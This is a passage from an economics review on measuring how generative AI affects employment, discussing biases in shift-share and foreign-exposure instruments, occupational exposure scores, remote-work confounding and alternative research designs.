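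The gap in adoption between leading and lagging sectors varies more across countries than the ranking of sectors does. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) relates workers' use of generative AI to how much the technology could help in their occupation. The relation is positive in all 35 European countries it covers, but about nine times as strong in Norway as in Romania or Portugal. Shifts taken from Portugal would therefore barely distinguish exposed regions from others.

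The ranking of sectors also predates chatbots. *A portrait of AI adopters across countries*, a 2023 OECD study, found AI use concentrated in information technology and professional services in 11 countries. A sector's position in a 2025 survey therefore partly reflects how much of its work people have long done on computers. This makes the first stage strong, but it also means that any event that affected computer-based work after 2020 can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

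### What else happened to computer-based work after 2020

The pandemic led technology companies to hire quickly, and they later cut jobs. Meta nearly doubled its staff, from about 45,000 at the end of 2019 to 86,000 at the end of 2022. It announced 11,000 job cuts on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet each announced at least 10,000 cuts the following January, and the cuts extended to European offices. A study that starts in 2022 includes these losses, which fall in the sectors that use AI most. If it starts in 2019, it also includes the earlier hiring, which partly offsets them.

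The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent in mid-2023, and the European Central Bank raised its deposit rate from −0.5 percent to 4 percent by September 2023. Higher rates hurt young software firms, whose profits are expected years later, but they also hurt builders, who are near the bottom of the AI ranking, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

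Spending on other software is a different kind of shock because it leads to AI adoption. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, which covers 15 OECD countries, found that advanced technologies tend to build on simpler ones and that firms' digitalisation and ICT skills are critical for adoption. In Finland, 85 percent of firms used cloud services in spring 2026 and 59 percent used customer relationship management software, according to Statistics Finland. If a firm replaces clerks with a cloud accounting system and adds an AI assistant a year later, the regression may attribute the lost jobs to the assistant.

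From 2022, firms in the United States had to spread their tax deductions for software development over several years, until Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in 2025. This change in the cost of software was specific to the United States. European adoption should reflect little of it, so a European instrument removes most of this shock, as intended.

Sectors rank nearly the same for remote work as for AI. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that Americans could do 37 percent of jobs entirely from home, including about three-quarters of those in finance and information but only about 4 percent in hotels and restaurants. Office workers who stay at home stop buying lunch in the city centre, and their employers can hire people in cheaper regions. Both effects would reduce employment in commuting zones with a lot of office work, where one would also look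 for job losses from AI.

### The bias when shocks hit the sectors that AI suits

In the earlier model of foreign adoption, a common shock c biased the estimate by changing how much of the technology firms adopted. The model assumed that the shock was unrelated to t, the advances in what the technology can do for each sector. For AI this assumption is doubtful, since the hiring boom and remote work were concentrated in the sectors where language models are most useful. If t and c have covariance C(t, c), then

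instrument bias = δ[C(t, c) + λV(c)] / [V(t) + 2λC(t, c) + λ²V(c)]

As before, δ is the direct effect of a shock on employment and λ is its effect on adoption. The table uses the earlier invented numbers, with δ = −0.4 and every variance equal to 1.

| How the common shock is related to AI | OLS bias | Instrument bias |
|---|---|---|
| It raises adoption (λ = 0.5) but is unrelated to where AI is useful | −0.27 | −0.16 |
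| It raises adoption and hits the sectors where AI is useful (C = 0.5) | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| It hits the sectors where AI is useful but does not affect adoption (λ = 0) | −0.20 | −0.20 |

In the last case, the instrument removes none of the bias, even though the shock does not lead any firm to adopt AI. A wave of layoffs after overhiring could be such a shock. A shock that raises employment, such as the boom of 2020 to 2022, reverses all the signs. A foreign-exposure study could therefore find that AI destroys jobs or creates them, depending on the first year of its data.

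### Industry adoption, productivity and jobs

Bick and colleagues tested whether industries that use more AI have grown differently by regressing growth in 10 broad industries in 29 European countries on the share of firms using AI in 2025. They controlled for differences between countries and between industries, so the regression in effect compares, say, Swedish and Italian IT firms after allowing for how the two countries differ in general. The table shows the change associated with a 10-percentage-point higher adoption rate, with p-values in brackets. The productivity data end in 2024 and the employment data in 2025.

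| | 2015–2019 | From 2019 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, points of growth a year | 0.25 (0.481) | 1.00 (0.025) | 2.59 (0.014) |
| The same, without outliers and utilities | 0.22 (0.582) | 0.57 (0.129) | 1.24 (0.002) |
| Employment, percent over the whole period | 2.5 (0.046) | −1.9 (0.116) | −0.6 (0.695) |
| The same, without outliers and utilities | 1.1 (0.441) | −2.2 (0.234) | −1.1 (0.419) |

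Industries that now use more AI had no unusual productivity growth before the pandemic, but their productivity has grown faster since, especially after 2022. Bick and colleagues compared each U.S. industry's productivity growth with its own trend from 2015 to 2019. Between late 2022 and late 2025, industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher had 2.9 percentage points more productivity growth relative to that trend.

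They don't claim that AI caused this growth, and its size is a reason for caution. Workers who used AI reported saving an average of 5.8 percent of their working time. At that rate, if 10 more workers in every 100 used it, output per hour would rise by about 0.6 percent, a fifth of the 2.9 points. Firms may gain more from AI than their workers notice, for instance by reorganising. But other events may also have raised productivity in the industries that use AI most. The American regression compares whole industries, as a foreign-exposure instrument does, so any shock that favoured office work could bias it.

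Bick and colleagues found no clear relation between AI use and employment in Europe or the United States. The European estimates are imprecise: the p-value for the period from 2022 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about a 3.4 percent fall in employment to about a 2.2 percent rise for each 10 percentage points of adoption.

Employment trends before 2020 make the employment result harder to interpret. Between 2015 and 2019, employment grew 2.5 percent more in industries where adoption would later be 10 percentage points higher. At that pace, these industries would have gained another 3.7 percent relative to others by 2025, but they lost 1.9 percent, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Without outliers and utilities, the difference is 3.9 points. AI might have caused this change, or whatever favoured these industries before 2020 might have ended. Their faster growth from 2015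 to 2019 could also be chance, since it is not significant in any version that drops outliers or utilities.

### American AI can affect European workers directly

Aldasoro and colleagues predicted European firms' AI use from that of American firms. They assumed that American adoption is related to a European firm's outcomes only because it predicts how likely that firm is to use AI. This exclusion restriction can fail in several ways, even without common shocks.

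An American software company that writes code more cheaply with AI can cut its prices and take customers from a German rival. The German company then lays off staff without having adopted AI itself. Aldasoro and colleagues compared firms within the same country, sector and year, so their estimate leaves out any such loss that affects a whole sector equally. A design that compares sectors, like that of the robot studies, would include it.

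Multinationals are a second route. If an American bank automates customer support at home, it may also close a call centre in Ireland. American multinationals also bring their management practices with them. Bick and colleagues cite earlier research showing that these firms' European establishments scored higher on management quality, and that better management explained most of their higher returns to computers. More AI use at such a firm in Europe would be a legitimate first stage, but if its management practices change at the same time, they may affect employment too.

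European firms also buy much of their technology from American suppliers. Three American companies held about 70 percent of the European cloud market in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*. When a supplier adds AI to accounting software that a French firm already uses, the firm may need fewer bookkeepers even though its manager still answers "no" to a survey question about AI. Bick and colleagues warn that their worker surveys miss AI use that people are unaware of.

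A weak first stage would magnify the bias from any of these routes.

For studies of American regions, such as Huang's, the influence runs through the instrument itself. If a boom in Silicon Valley also raises AI use in the same sectors in Europe, European adoption contains a fraction κ of the American shock that it was supposed to exclude. In the model with no link between t and c,

instrument bias = δλ[V(c) + κV(d)] / {V(t) + λ²[V(c) + κV(d)]}

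With the same invented numbers, the bias is −0.16 if κ = 0 and −0.22 if κ = 0.5. If κ = 1, it is −0.27, the same as the OLS bias.

### Tests on earlier periods

Bick and colleagues' productivity result passes a test for existing trends in 2015 to 2019, before the technology arrived. That test cannot detect shocks that began in 2020, so it does not rule out an effect of the pandemic.

The years from 2019 to 2022 are a better test of these shocks, because the pandemic had begun and chatbots had not yet appeared. In Europe, adoption that was ten percentage points higher in 2025 was associated with job losses of 1.9 percent from 2019 to 2025 and 0.6 percent from 2022 to 2025, which implies a loss of about 1.3 percent from 2019 to 2022. The share of European firms using AI did not grow between 2021 and 2023, so AI can hardly have caused most of the decline. This calculation is only suggestive,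 because neither estimate is statistically significant and the two samples differ slightly.

The hiring boom began to reverse within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and even this test can't separate that reversal, or any other shock with the same timing, from the effects of chatbots.

### Controls for digital intensity

Economists could also control for how computerised each sector was before 2020. This should remove much of the effect of the hiring boom, software spending and remote work, but it also removes much of the difference in AI use between sectors.

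The second case in the table of biases, with a bias of −0.23, illustrates the drawback. Suppose digital intensity accounts for half the variance of t, half the variance of the common shock, and all of the covariance between the two. The table compares three regressions, assuming that employment is equally noisy in each.

| Control | Instrument bias | Covariance of domestic and foreign adoption | Standard error, relative to no control |
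|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.23 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Digital intensity | −0.16 | 0.63 | 1.85 |
| The common shock itself | 0 | 0.75 | 1.65 |

Controlling for digital intensity removes less than a third of the bias but nearly two-thirds of the covariance on which the first stage depends. A direct measure of the shock, such as each sector's hiring between 2020 and 2022, would, if accurate, remove more of the bias and less of the covariance, but it would still raise the standard error by 65 percent. An estimate like Huang's, which is only 2.4 times its standard error, would no longer be significant.

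Adding controls also weakens the relation between occupational exposure and AI use in real data. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, the coefficient is 0.595 after controlling for country, age, sex and whether a worker was born abroad. Adding education, seniority and computer use lowers it to 0.335, and adding employment status and industry lowers it to 0.258. More than half of the relation that an exposure measure relies on is therefore shared with these other traits. The remaining coefficient is still five times its standard error, but those regressions use data on individual workers, and a shift-share instrument with 27 industries has much less variation.

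### Differences in national rules and access

Comparing the same industry in different countries removes every shock that hits the industry equally everywhere. Bick and colleagues did this in their European regressions, but it leaves no role for a foreign-exposure instrument. Let xⱼₖ be the adoption of industry j in country k, one of N countries, and let the instrument be the average adoption in the others:

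zⱼₖ = (Σₘ xⱼₘ − xⱼₖ) / (N − 1)

The total Σₘ xⱼₘ is the same for every country, so an industry effect absorbs it. This leaves −xⱼₖ / (N − 1) as the instrument, which is domestic adoption multiplied by a negative constant. Two-stage least squares then gives exactly the OLS estimate, including any bias from domestic shocks.

Economists therefore need another reason why the same industry uses more AI in one country than in another. Cette and colleagues multiplied a national rule by a trait of the industry, measured in the United States. One example is the strictness of a country's firing laws multiplied by how often American firms in the industry replace their staff. But strict firing laws slow layoffs as well as AI adoption, so they would be a poor instrument for AI's effect on jobs. Cette and colleagues also found lower adoption where digital markets are heavily regulated, and this regulation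 is less directly linked to hiring. But their measure of it varies with each industry's digital intensity, so a shock that hit digital industries harder in heavily regulated countries would bias the estimate.

Differences between countries in access to an AI product would give cleaner variation, but so far they have been short. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 and to people in the EU in July. Firms rarely change staffing over such short periods, and workers could switch to other tools.

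### Lags between countries

Although AI became available everywhere at once, firms in some countries use it far more than others. In 2025, more than 35 percent of firms used it in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, compared with less than 10 percent in Greece, Poland and Romania. The standard deviation of this share across countries rose from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025, and countries that led early mostly stayed ahead. An economist could therefore use Danish adoption between 2023 and 2025 to predict Greek adoption a few years later, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo used countries ahead of the United States in adopting robots.

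The lag would help against shocks that end before Greek firms adopt AI. For example, the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 would affect the Danish figures but not necessarily Greek hiring in 2027. The lag would not help against slower changes, such as remote work or a long decline in clerical jobs. It may also be too short. Finnish adoption rose by 17 percentage points in one year, so a country 20 points behind could catch up before annual employment data show much effect.

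Few countries have adopted AI ahead of the United States, so the method has little to draw on for American regions. In early 2025, 7 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods and services, and only Sweden and Austria had a larger share. American workers were also more likely to use AI than workers in any of the six European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed. European adoption is therefore of little use for predicting where AI will spread next in America.

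## Whether a region's mix of industries shows who is exposed to AI

The foreign-exposure design uses each region's mix of industries to infer where a technology is in use. This worked well for robots, because almost all industrial robots are in factories. AI is harder to locate this way, because people use it to write, program and search documents, and they do this work in hospitals, banks and car companies.

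*You're (not) Hired*, a U.S. Census Bureau paper, ranked detailed industries by AI exposure and found that a few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth. But within most sectors, higher exposure was associated with fewer early-career hires. A measure that gives each broad sector a single value doesn't capture these differences.

### Head offices and branches

Suppose a country has two zones of equal size, each with 20 percent of its workers in banking and 80 percent in retail. The banks and retail chains have their head offices in zone H and mostly branches and shops in zone B. Half of office workers use AI, as do a tenth of other workers.

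| | Zone H (head offices) | Zone B (branches) |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers, share of bank staff | 90% | 40% |
| Office workers, share of retail staff | 30% | 5% |
| Office workers, share of all workers | 0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 30 = 42% | 0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 5 = 12% |
| Actual AI use | 0.42 × 50 + 0.58 × 10 = 26.8% | 0.12 × 50 + 0.88 × 10 = 14.8% |
| AI use predicted from industries | 20.8% | 20.8% |

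Nationally, 36 percent of bank staff and 17 percent of retail staff use AI. Both zones have 20 percent of their staff in banks and 80 percent in retail, so the industry mix predicts the same rate of AI use in each, 0.20 × 36 + 0.80 × 17 = 20.8 percent. Actual use is almost twice as high in zone H as in zone B.

This error would bias the estimates if head offices and research centres cluster where the industries that use the most AI are already large. If they were scattered without regard to industry, it would only make the estimates less precise. Suppose the industries in two zones predict a gap of 5 points in AI use, but the actual gap is 10. If employment fell 1 point further in the zone with more AI, the true effect would be a fall of 0.1 points in employment per point of AI use, but the regression would give 0.2. Data on actual AI use in each zone would correct this, but Huang's study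 has none.

Barbour and Markusen (2007), in *Regional Occupational and Industrial Structure*, tested how well industries predicted occupations in eleven Californian metropolitan areas in 1997. They assumed that each local industry had the same mix of jobs as it did nationally. This often gave a reasonable approximation, but it failed for high-tech research and information technology, which are among the heaviest users of AI today.

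The approximation has probably become worse since then. Gervais, Markusen and Venables found in *Regional specialisation* that American states became more specialised by occupation and less specialised by industry between 1990 and 2019. They attribute this to the falling cost of dividing a firm's work between regions. New York's finance and marketing staff, for example, work for many industries.

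### How economists score occupations

A shift-share measure built on occupations would tell zone H from zone B:

exposure of place r = Σₒ (shareᵣₒ × scoreₒ)

The share is now occupation o's fraction of local employment, and the score measures how much AI could help with the occupation's work. The most cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, which a team led by OpenAI researchers released in 2023. The team took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a U.S. Department of Labor database. People and a language model judged whether AI could at least halve the time a worker needs for each task without lowering quality.

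| Class | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI would not halve the time | 0 |
| E1 | A language model alone would halve it | 1 |
| E2 | It would do so only with additional software | 0.5 |
| E3 | It would do so only if it could also process images | 0.5 |

An occupation's score is an average over its tasks. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, three in E1, four in E2 and three in E0, its score is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5.

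*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that these scores describe what was technically feasible in early 2023, and that later studies often omit the original warnings about their limits. The scores do not show whether anyone uses AI, or whether it replaces workers or helps them. They are also fixed for each occupation, so "shifts" is a loose term for them. A true foreign-exposure instrument would replace each score with the share of workers in that occupation abroad who use AI.

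O\*NET covers 923 occupations, far more than the 19 industries in the robot study, but they are not 923 independent comparisons. AI exposure scores are high for most office jobs and low for most manual ones, so anything that favoured office work over manual work would affect hundreds of occupations at once.

### Different raters and platforms give different scores

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine language models rate 44 tasks in each of 25 British occupation groups, using the same instructions and a lower threshold, a time saving of 25 percent. The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. The models' rankings were much more similar, with pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.92.

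For a regional regression, how a model ranks occupations matters more than how high it scores them. If one model rates every occupation 0.2 higher than another, every region's exposure rises by 0.2 and the differences between regions stay the same. But the choice of model matters a great deal for any claim about how many workers are exposed.

The instructions given to the models can reduce the disagreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three models using the *GPTs are GPTs* instructions agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of tasks, with average scores ranging from 0.14 to 0.51. The paper's own index scores how feasible it is to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Two other models' occupation scores on this index had correlations of about 0.97 with the main model's, though models that agree can still share the same mistake.

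Some of the disagreement comes from how much credit an index gives to tasks that need additional software, not from what AI can do. In the example above, the occupation scores 0.3 if these tasks get no credit, 0.5 if they get half and 0.7 if they get full credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rated 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks with seven models and found that most of the gap between their labels and those of *GPTs are GPTs* is in these tasks. At half credit, the version of their index adjusted to actual AI use gives fewer exposed workers than *GPTs are GPTs* does, but with no credit it gives more. They regard the amount of credit as a choice that no data can settle.

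Exposure scores based on records of actual AI use depend on who uses each platform. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of American employment but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A score based on these conversations therefore rises with Claude's popularity in an occupation as well as with AI's usefulness there. Mouchel and colleagues found that adjusting scores to Claude use moved exposure towards better-paid occupations.

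Yin and Ogut ran the same regression on American employment from 2015 to 2024 with ten versions of an AI exposure score, changing only the source of the AI conversations used to build it. One standard deviation more exposure lowered employment after 2022 by an estimated 0.12 percentage points with the earliest consumer data from Claude, and by 0.22 points with the latest. The estimated effect was positive with data from Anthropic's business customers, in every release that included them.

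They then corrected each occupation's score for how much the platform over- or under-represented that occupation. This shrank the estimate based on Claude by 93 percent, and it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce as a whole, shrank by 42 percent and remained statistically significant. The correction cannot adjust for differences in the tasks that people within an occupation bring to a platform.

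### AI use and changing tasks in 35 European countries

Surveys of workers avoid the selection problem in data from an AI platform, which cover only the platform's customers. *From Exposure to Adoption*, by Golo Henseke, uses face-to-face interviews from 2024 with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. About 12 percent used AI tools such as ChatGPT at work, with shares ranging from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

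Occupational scores predicted AI use well. In 2024, 1.5 percent of workers in the fifth with the lowest scores used AI, compared with nearly 25 percent in the highest fifth. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rate of AI use 10.1 percentage points higher. After controls for education, computer use, workplace and industry, the difference was still 4.9 points, with a standard error of 0.7. Since this compares people within the same industry, occupations provide information about AI use that an industry mix does not. But most workers in even the highest fifth did not use AI.

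Henseke also studied whether AI had changed people's work. Among computer users, those who used AI were 13 points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones. But people whose jobs are already changing may be quicker to try AI. Henseke therefore grouped computer users into 344 cells, each a broad occupation in one country, and used an instrument for each cell's AI use:

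instrumentₒₖ = scoreₒ × average AI use in country k, leaving out the cell itself

Henseke calls the score the share and the country average the shift. Neither term has its usual meaning, because the score is not a fraction of employment and the shift differs between countries. The regression controls for each occupation and each country, so in effect it tests whether the difference in task change between exposed and other occupations is larger in countries where people use more AI. The shifts are domestic, so a shock to Danish office work would stay in the estimate for Denmark.

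The table gives the estimated change in the share of workers reporting each outcome if AI use in a cell rose from none of the workers to all of them. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Tasks removed | Tasks created |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.186 (0.069) | 0.647 (0.056) |
| Controls for occupation and country | 0.032 (0.089) | 0.205 (0.095) |
| With the instrument | −0.251 (0.134) | 0.100 (0.164) |
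| With the instrument and a control for remote work | −0.476 (0.275) | −0.006 (0.283) |

Henseke concludes that early AI use had no detectable effect on removed or new tasks. The estimate for removed tasks is more informative. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.51 to 0.01, which, if the instrument is valid, rules out an effect as large as the 0.13 gap between AI users and non-users. The interval for new tasks runs from about −0.22 to 0.42, so the effect could be zero or four times the 0.10 gap in new tasks.

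The survey also covers only people in work, so it leaves out anyone who lost a job because of AI. Most interviews took place about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms had had time to reorganise.

### Remote work and other software

In Henseke's European study, controlling for remote work lowered the first-stage F-statistic from 43.2 to 18.7. Part of the instrument's strength therefore came from the general spread of digital work.

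Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined the same problem using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They found a rank correlation of 0.77 across occupations between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work. They argue that remote work could reduce junior hiring because it makes new staff harder to supervise and train.

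When Lambert and Schindler entered AI exposure and remote-work exposure separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either was associated with a fall of about 4 to 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they entered both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

If remote work lowered the junior share by 5 points and AI did nothing, a regression with AI exposure alone would still find a fall of about 0.77 × 5 = 3.9 points, assuming that the ordinary correlation between the two exposures is also 0.77. The same would happen in reverse if AI were the only cause, so separate regressions cannot show which one was responsible. A regression that includes both exposures can, but a correlation of 0.77 raises its standard errors by more than half. It also tends to attribute the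 effect to whichever exposure economists measure better. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and found that only implausibly large errors in the AI scores could explain their result. They also found that firms and regions that actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reaches a different result by comparing occupations whose AI exposure rose by different amounts. Controlling for the change in remote work left the relative fall in young people's employment almost unchanged. Controlling for the level of remote work as well reduced the fall by a third to a half. Remote work therefore probably explains part of what economists had attributed to AI, but how much depends on the outcome and on how they measure exposure.

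In Britain, Henseke and colleagues found that online vacancies fell after 2022 in more exposed occupations, whichever of nine models rated them. When they allowed occupations suited to remote work to follow their own path over time, the estimates became significant increases using seven models' ratings and small decreases using the other two.

### Forty digital technologies at once

Other changes besides remote work reached the same workers as AI. Prytkova, Petit and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, tried to separate 40 technologies, including machine learning, industrial automation, mobile payments and 3D printing. They grouped 190,714 patented inventions into these technologies by the meaning of their titles, then scored how closely each group matched the official descriptions of industries. They calculated each region's exposure by multiplying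 the industry scores by the region's employment shares in 2010, and related that exposure to employment in 320 European regions between 2012 and 2019.

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to all 40 technologies together raised the share of people in work by 0.91 percentage points, or 0.96 after controlling for the region's share of industrial jobs. Employment rose among workers with low and high education but fell by 0.30 points among those with a middle level of education. Later exposure did not predict overall employment from 2002 to 2009, which is evidence against a long-standing trend explaining the result.

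The instrument adds little to this evidence. Prytkova and colleagues recalculated the scores without European patents, but these were only 7.1 percent of the total, so the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.99. The first-stage coefficient is about 1.00 and the F-statistics exceed 1.6 million. Because the instrument is nearly identical to the variable it is meant to correct, its estimate must be almost the same as the OLS estimate.

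The causal argument therefore depends on the scores being as good as randomly assigned across industries, but the data cover only ten broad industry groups. The effective number of groups is only 5.95, while Borusyak and colleagues found that their tests worked reasonably well with as few as 20.

Prytkova and colleagues found that machine learning had no significant effect on employment when they considered it alone, but reduced employment once they controlled for exposure to related technologies and to all the others. They argue that firms adopt many of these technologies together, so an estimate for one of them includes gains from the rest. The same problem could affect any study of AI that leaves out other software, as Huang's does.

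The separate estimates are fragile, however, because all 40 exposures are weighted sums of the same ten industry shares. The equivalent regression across industries uses ten observations to estimate at least four coefficients for each technology: a constant, the technology itself, its close relatives and everything else. A small change in one industry's score could move a technology from one category to another.

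### Effects that reach other zones

Better scores and finer occupations would not fix a problem with comparing regions. A regional regression assumes that employment in a zone depends only on that zone's own exposure. This assumption is likely to fail with AI because people can do much of the affected work remotely, so exposure in one zone can affect employment in another, which economists call interference.

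Online services are one way that AI adoption in one region can affect workers in another. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews studies of online freelance markets, which generally find that generative AI reduced demand or earnings in tasks such as writing and translation. A translator in Omaha can lose work because publishers in New York use a chatbot, even if nobody in Omaha uses one.

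Remote jobs can also expose workers to AI adoption outside their region. *Remote work expands pathways to upward career mobility* (2026) describes how these jobs let workers reach employers outside their local labour market without moving. If a software company in Seattle adopts AI and cuts remote staff who live in Boise, Boise's employment rate falls.

The size of the resulting error depends on where the losses land. Let x be the percentage of workers in a zone who use AI, and x̄ the national average. Suppose that each point of use lowers employment by b points in total, and that a fraction m of the loss spreads evenly over the whole country. Then

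change in employment of zone r = −b[(1 − m)xᵣ + mx̄]

A regression of employment changes on AI use across zones gives a slope of −b(1 − m). The rest of the effect, −bmx̄, is the same in every zone, so it goes into the constant. If b = 0.1 and m = 0.3, employment falls by 2.50 points in zone H, where 26.8 percent use AI, and by 1.66 points in zone B, where 14.8 percent do. Dividing the 0.84-point difference in employment losses by the 12-point difference in AI use gives a loss of 0.07 points per point of use, rather than the true 0.1. The regression would therefore miss 30 percent of the loss even if AI use were measured perfectly.

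Firms with many sites can cause a worse error, because their job losses do not spread evenly across sites. Suppose a bank's head office in zone H starts using AI to process loan applications that branch clerks in zone B used to handle. The AI use is in H and the lost jobs are in B, so AI would appear to protect employment under an occupational measure. The industry measure would show no difference in exposure between the two zones. The division of work between regions that Gervais and colleagues describe makes such cases more common.

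Interference can also exaggerate job gains. If firms in zone H use AI to win customers from firms elsewhere, H gains jobs and other zones lose them. In the regression, AI would appear to create jobs even if the national total did not change.

With larger regions, more of these spillovers stay within a region, but there are fewer regions to compare. Comparing occupations nationally would include the translator in Omaha and the remote worker in Boise, since it counts people wherever they live. It would still miss anyone who moved into another occupation, and any change that affected all occupations equally.

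As with robots, comparing zones also misses any effect common to all of them. For example, cheaper AI services can lower prices and raise spending even in zones where few people use AI.

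## Other sources of variation in AI use and what they find

Firms and workers differ in how much AI they use for many reasons besides their industry, some of which may have little to do with how many people a firm would have employed anyway. Economists have used differences in firms' ties to particular universities, employers' encouragement to use AI, the kind of work an occupation involves, firms' share price movements, and access to an AI tool. None of these designs relies on the mix of industries in a commuting zone.

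### Universities that trained AI specialists

In the 2010s, a firm that wanted its own AI systems usually had to hire specialists, who were scarce. Firms that had long recruited from universities with strong AI research could find them more easily. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, studied how firms' staff changed as they invested in AI. The same group measured this investment from 235 million résumés and used recruiting ties as an instrument for it. The instrument works like a shift-share measure, with universities in place of industries:

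exposure of firm i = Σᵤ (shareᵢᵤ × strengthᵤ)

The share is the fraction of the firm's earlier recruits who came from university u, and the strength is a measure of that university's AI research before firms' demand for it took off. If one bank took 30 percent of its recruits from strong universities and another took 5 percent, the first was better placed to hire AI specialists. A foreign-exposure instrument would give both banks the same value. University ties let economists compare the two banks directly, so a shock that hits all banks equally does not affect the comparison.

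Firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly by introducing new products, and these results held in the instrumental-variable estimates. Their workforces also became more educated, with smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff.

The exclusion restriction is doubtful, because a university that is strong in AI is probably strong in computing generally. A firm that recruits there also gets good programmers and engineers, who could help it grow without any AI. The estimates also describe individual firms. If a firm's new products take customers from its rivals, its staff can grow while total employment stays the same.

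Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, asked which jobs shrink inside a firm that uses AI. They used résumés to identify what each firm used AI for between 2010 and 2023, then measured how closely those uses matched each occupation's tasks. In their model, demand for an occupation falls with the average exposure of its tasks but rises if the exposure is concentrated in a few of them. Suppose AI can do 30 percent of the work in two occupations, doing part of every task in one and all of three tasks out of ten in the other. Workers in the second occupation can move their time to the other seven tasks, so their employer has more reason to keep them.

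The first version of the study, from February 2025, used hiring ties between firms as the instrument. If a company often hired from another company that was building up its AI staff, it was likely to gain AI staff too. Hampole and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure lowered an occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14 percent, while the same rise in concentration increased it by about 8 percent. The revised version uses historical university ties instead. It again finds that AI replaces labour in exposed tasks, but that growth at firms using AI offsets most of the loss, leaving a modest effect on total employment.

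In the February version, the instrument gave a larger estimate of AI's effect on firms' growth than OLS did, which is a reason for caution. If thriving firms had simply bought more AI, one would expect the instrument to give a smaller estimate. The instrument may have corrected errors in counting AI staff, but hiring ties may also spread growth between firms through channels other than AI.

### Danish employers that encouraged chatbots

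In the RF Berlin study of 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that 41 percent of workers had used an AI chatbot at work if their employer did nothing to promote it, compared with 76 percent if the employer encouraged use. The firm traits they could observe, such as age and productivity, explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations.

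Humlum and Vestergaard compared monthly changes in pay and hours before and after ChatGPT's release. Comparing pay levels would have been misleading because chatbot users already earned more than similar non-users before ChatGPT, about 9 percent more if their employer encouraged chatbot use and about 4 percent more otherwise. These gaps had not changed by December 2024, and the confidence intervals rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2 percent in either direction. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change either, with the same 2 percent bound.

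The 2 percent bound on hours is a reduced form, so it applies to the effect of encouragement, not of chatbot use itself. Encouragement raised the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot from 41 to 76 percent. If encouragement affects hours only through use, the bound on the effect of use is 2 / 0.35, or about 6 percent. Encouragement raised daily use only from 7 to 18 percent of workers, so if only daily use matters, the bound is 2 / 0.11, or about 18 percent. For earnings, Humlum and Vestergaard compared daily users with non-users directly and found no effect.

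About 17 percent of chatbot users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8 percent of those whose employers did not. Users also changed occupations more often than non-users, and tended to move into better-paid ones. Humlum and Vestergaard say that newcomers may find chatbots especially useful, so changing occupations could lead to chatbot use as well as the reverse.

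The comparison assumes that workplaces that encourage chatbot use and those that don't would have changed in the same way without chatbots, and it misses any effect common to both. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that this shared effect must be small, because adopters can affect other firms only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes. That argument fails if firms stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work, whether or not they encourage its use today.

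The share of early-career workers fell in several of Denmark's exposed occupations, with an overall decline of about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an extra fall of more than 0.33 points at workplaces that encourage chatbot use. About 43 percent of workplaces encourage it, so adoption explains at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of the decline, unless it also affected the other workplaces.

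### Young workers in exposed occupations

ChatGPT could do far more of a clerk's work than a roofer's. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used this difference in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to study ADP payroll records for a sample of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by their AI exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

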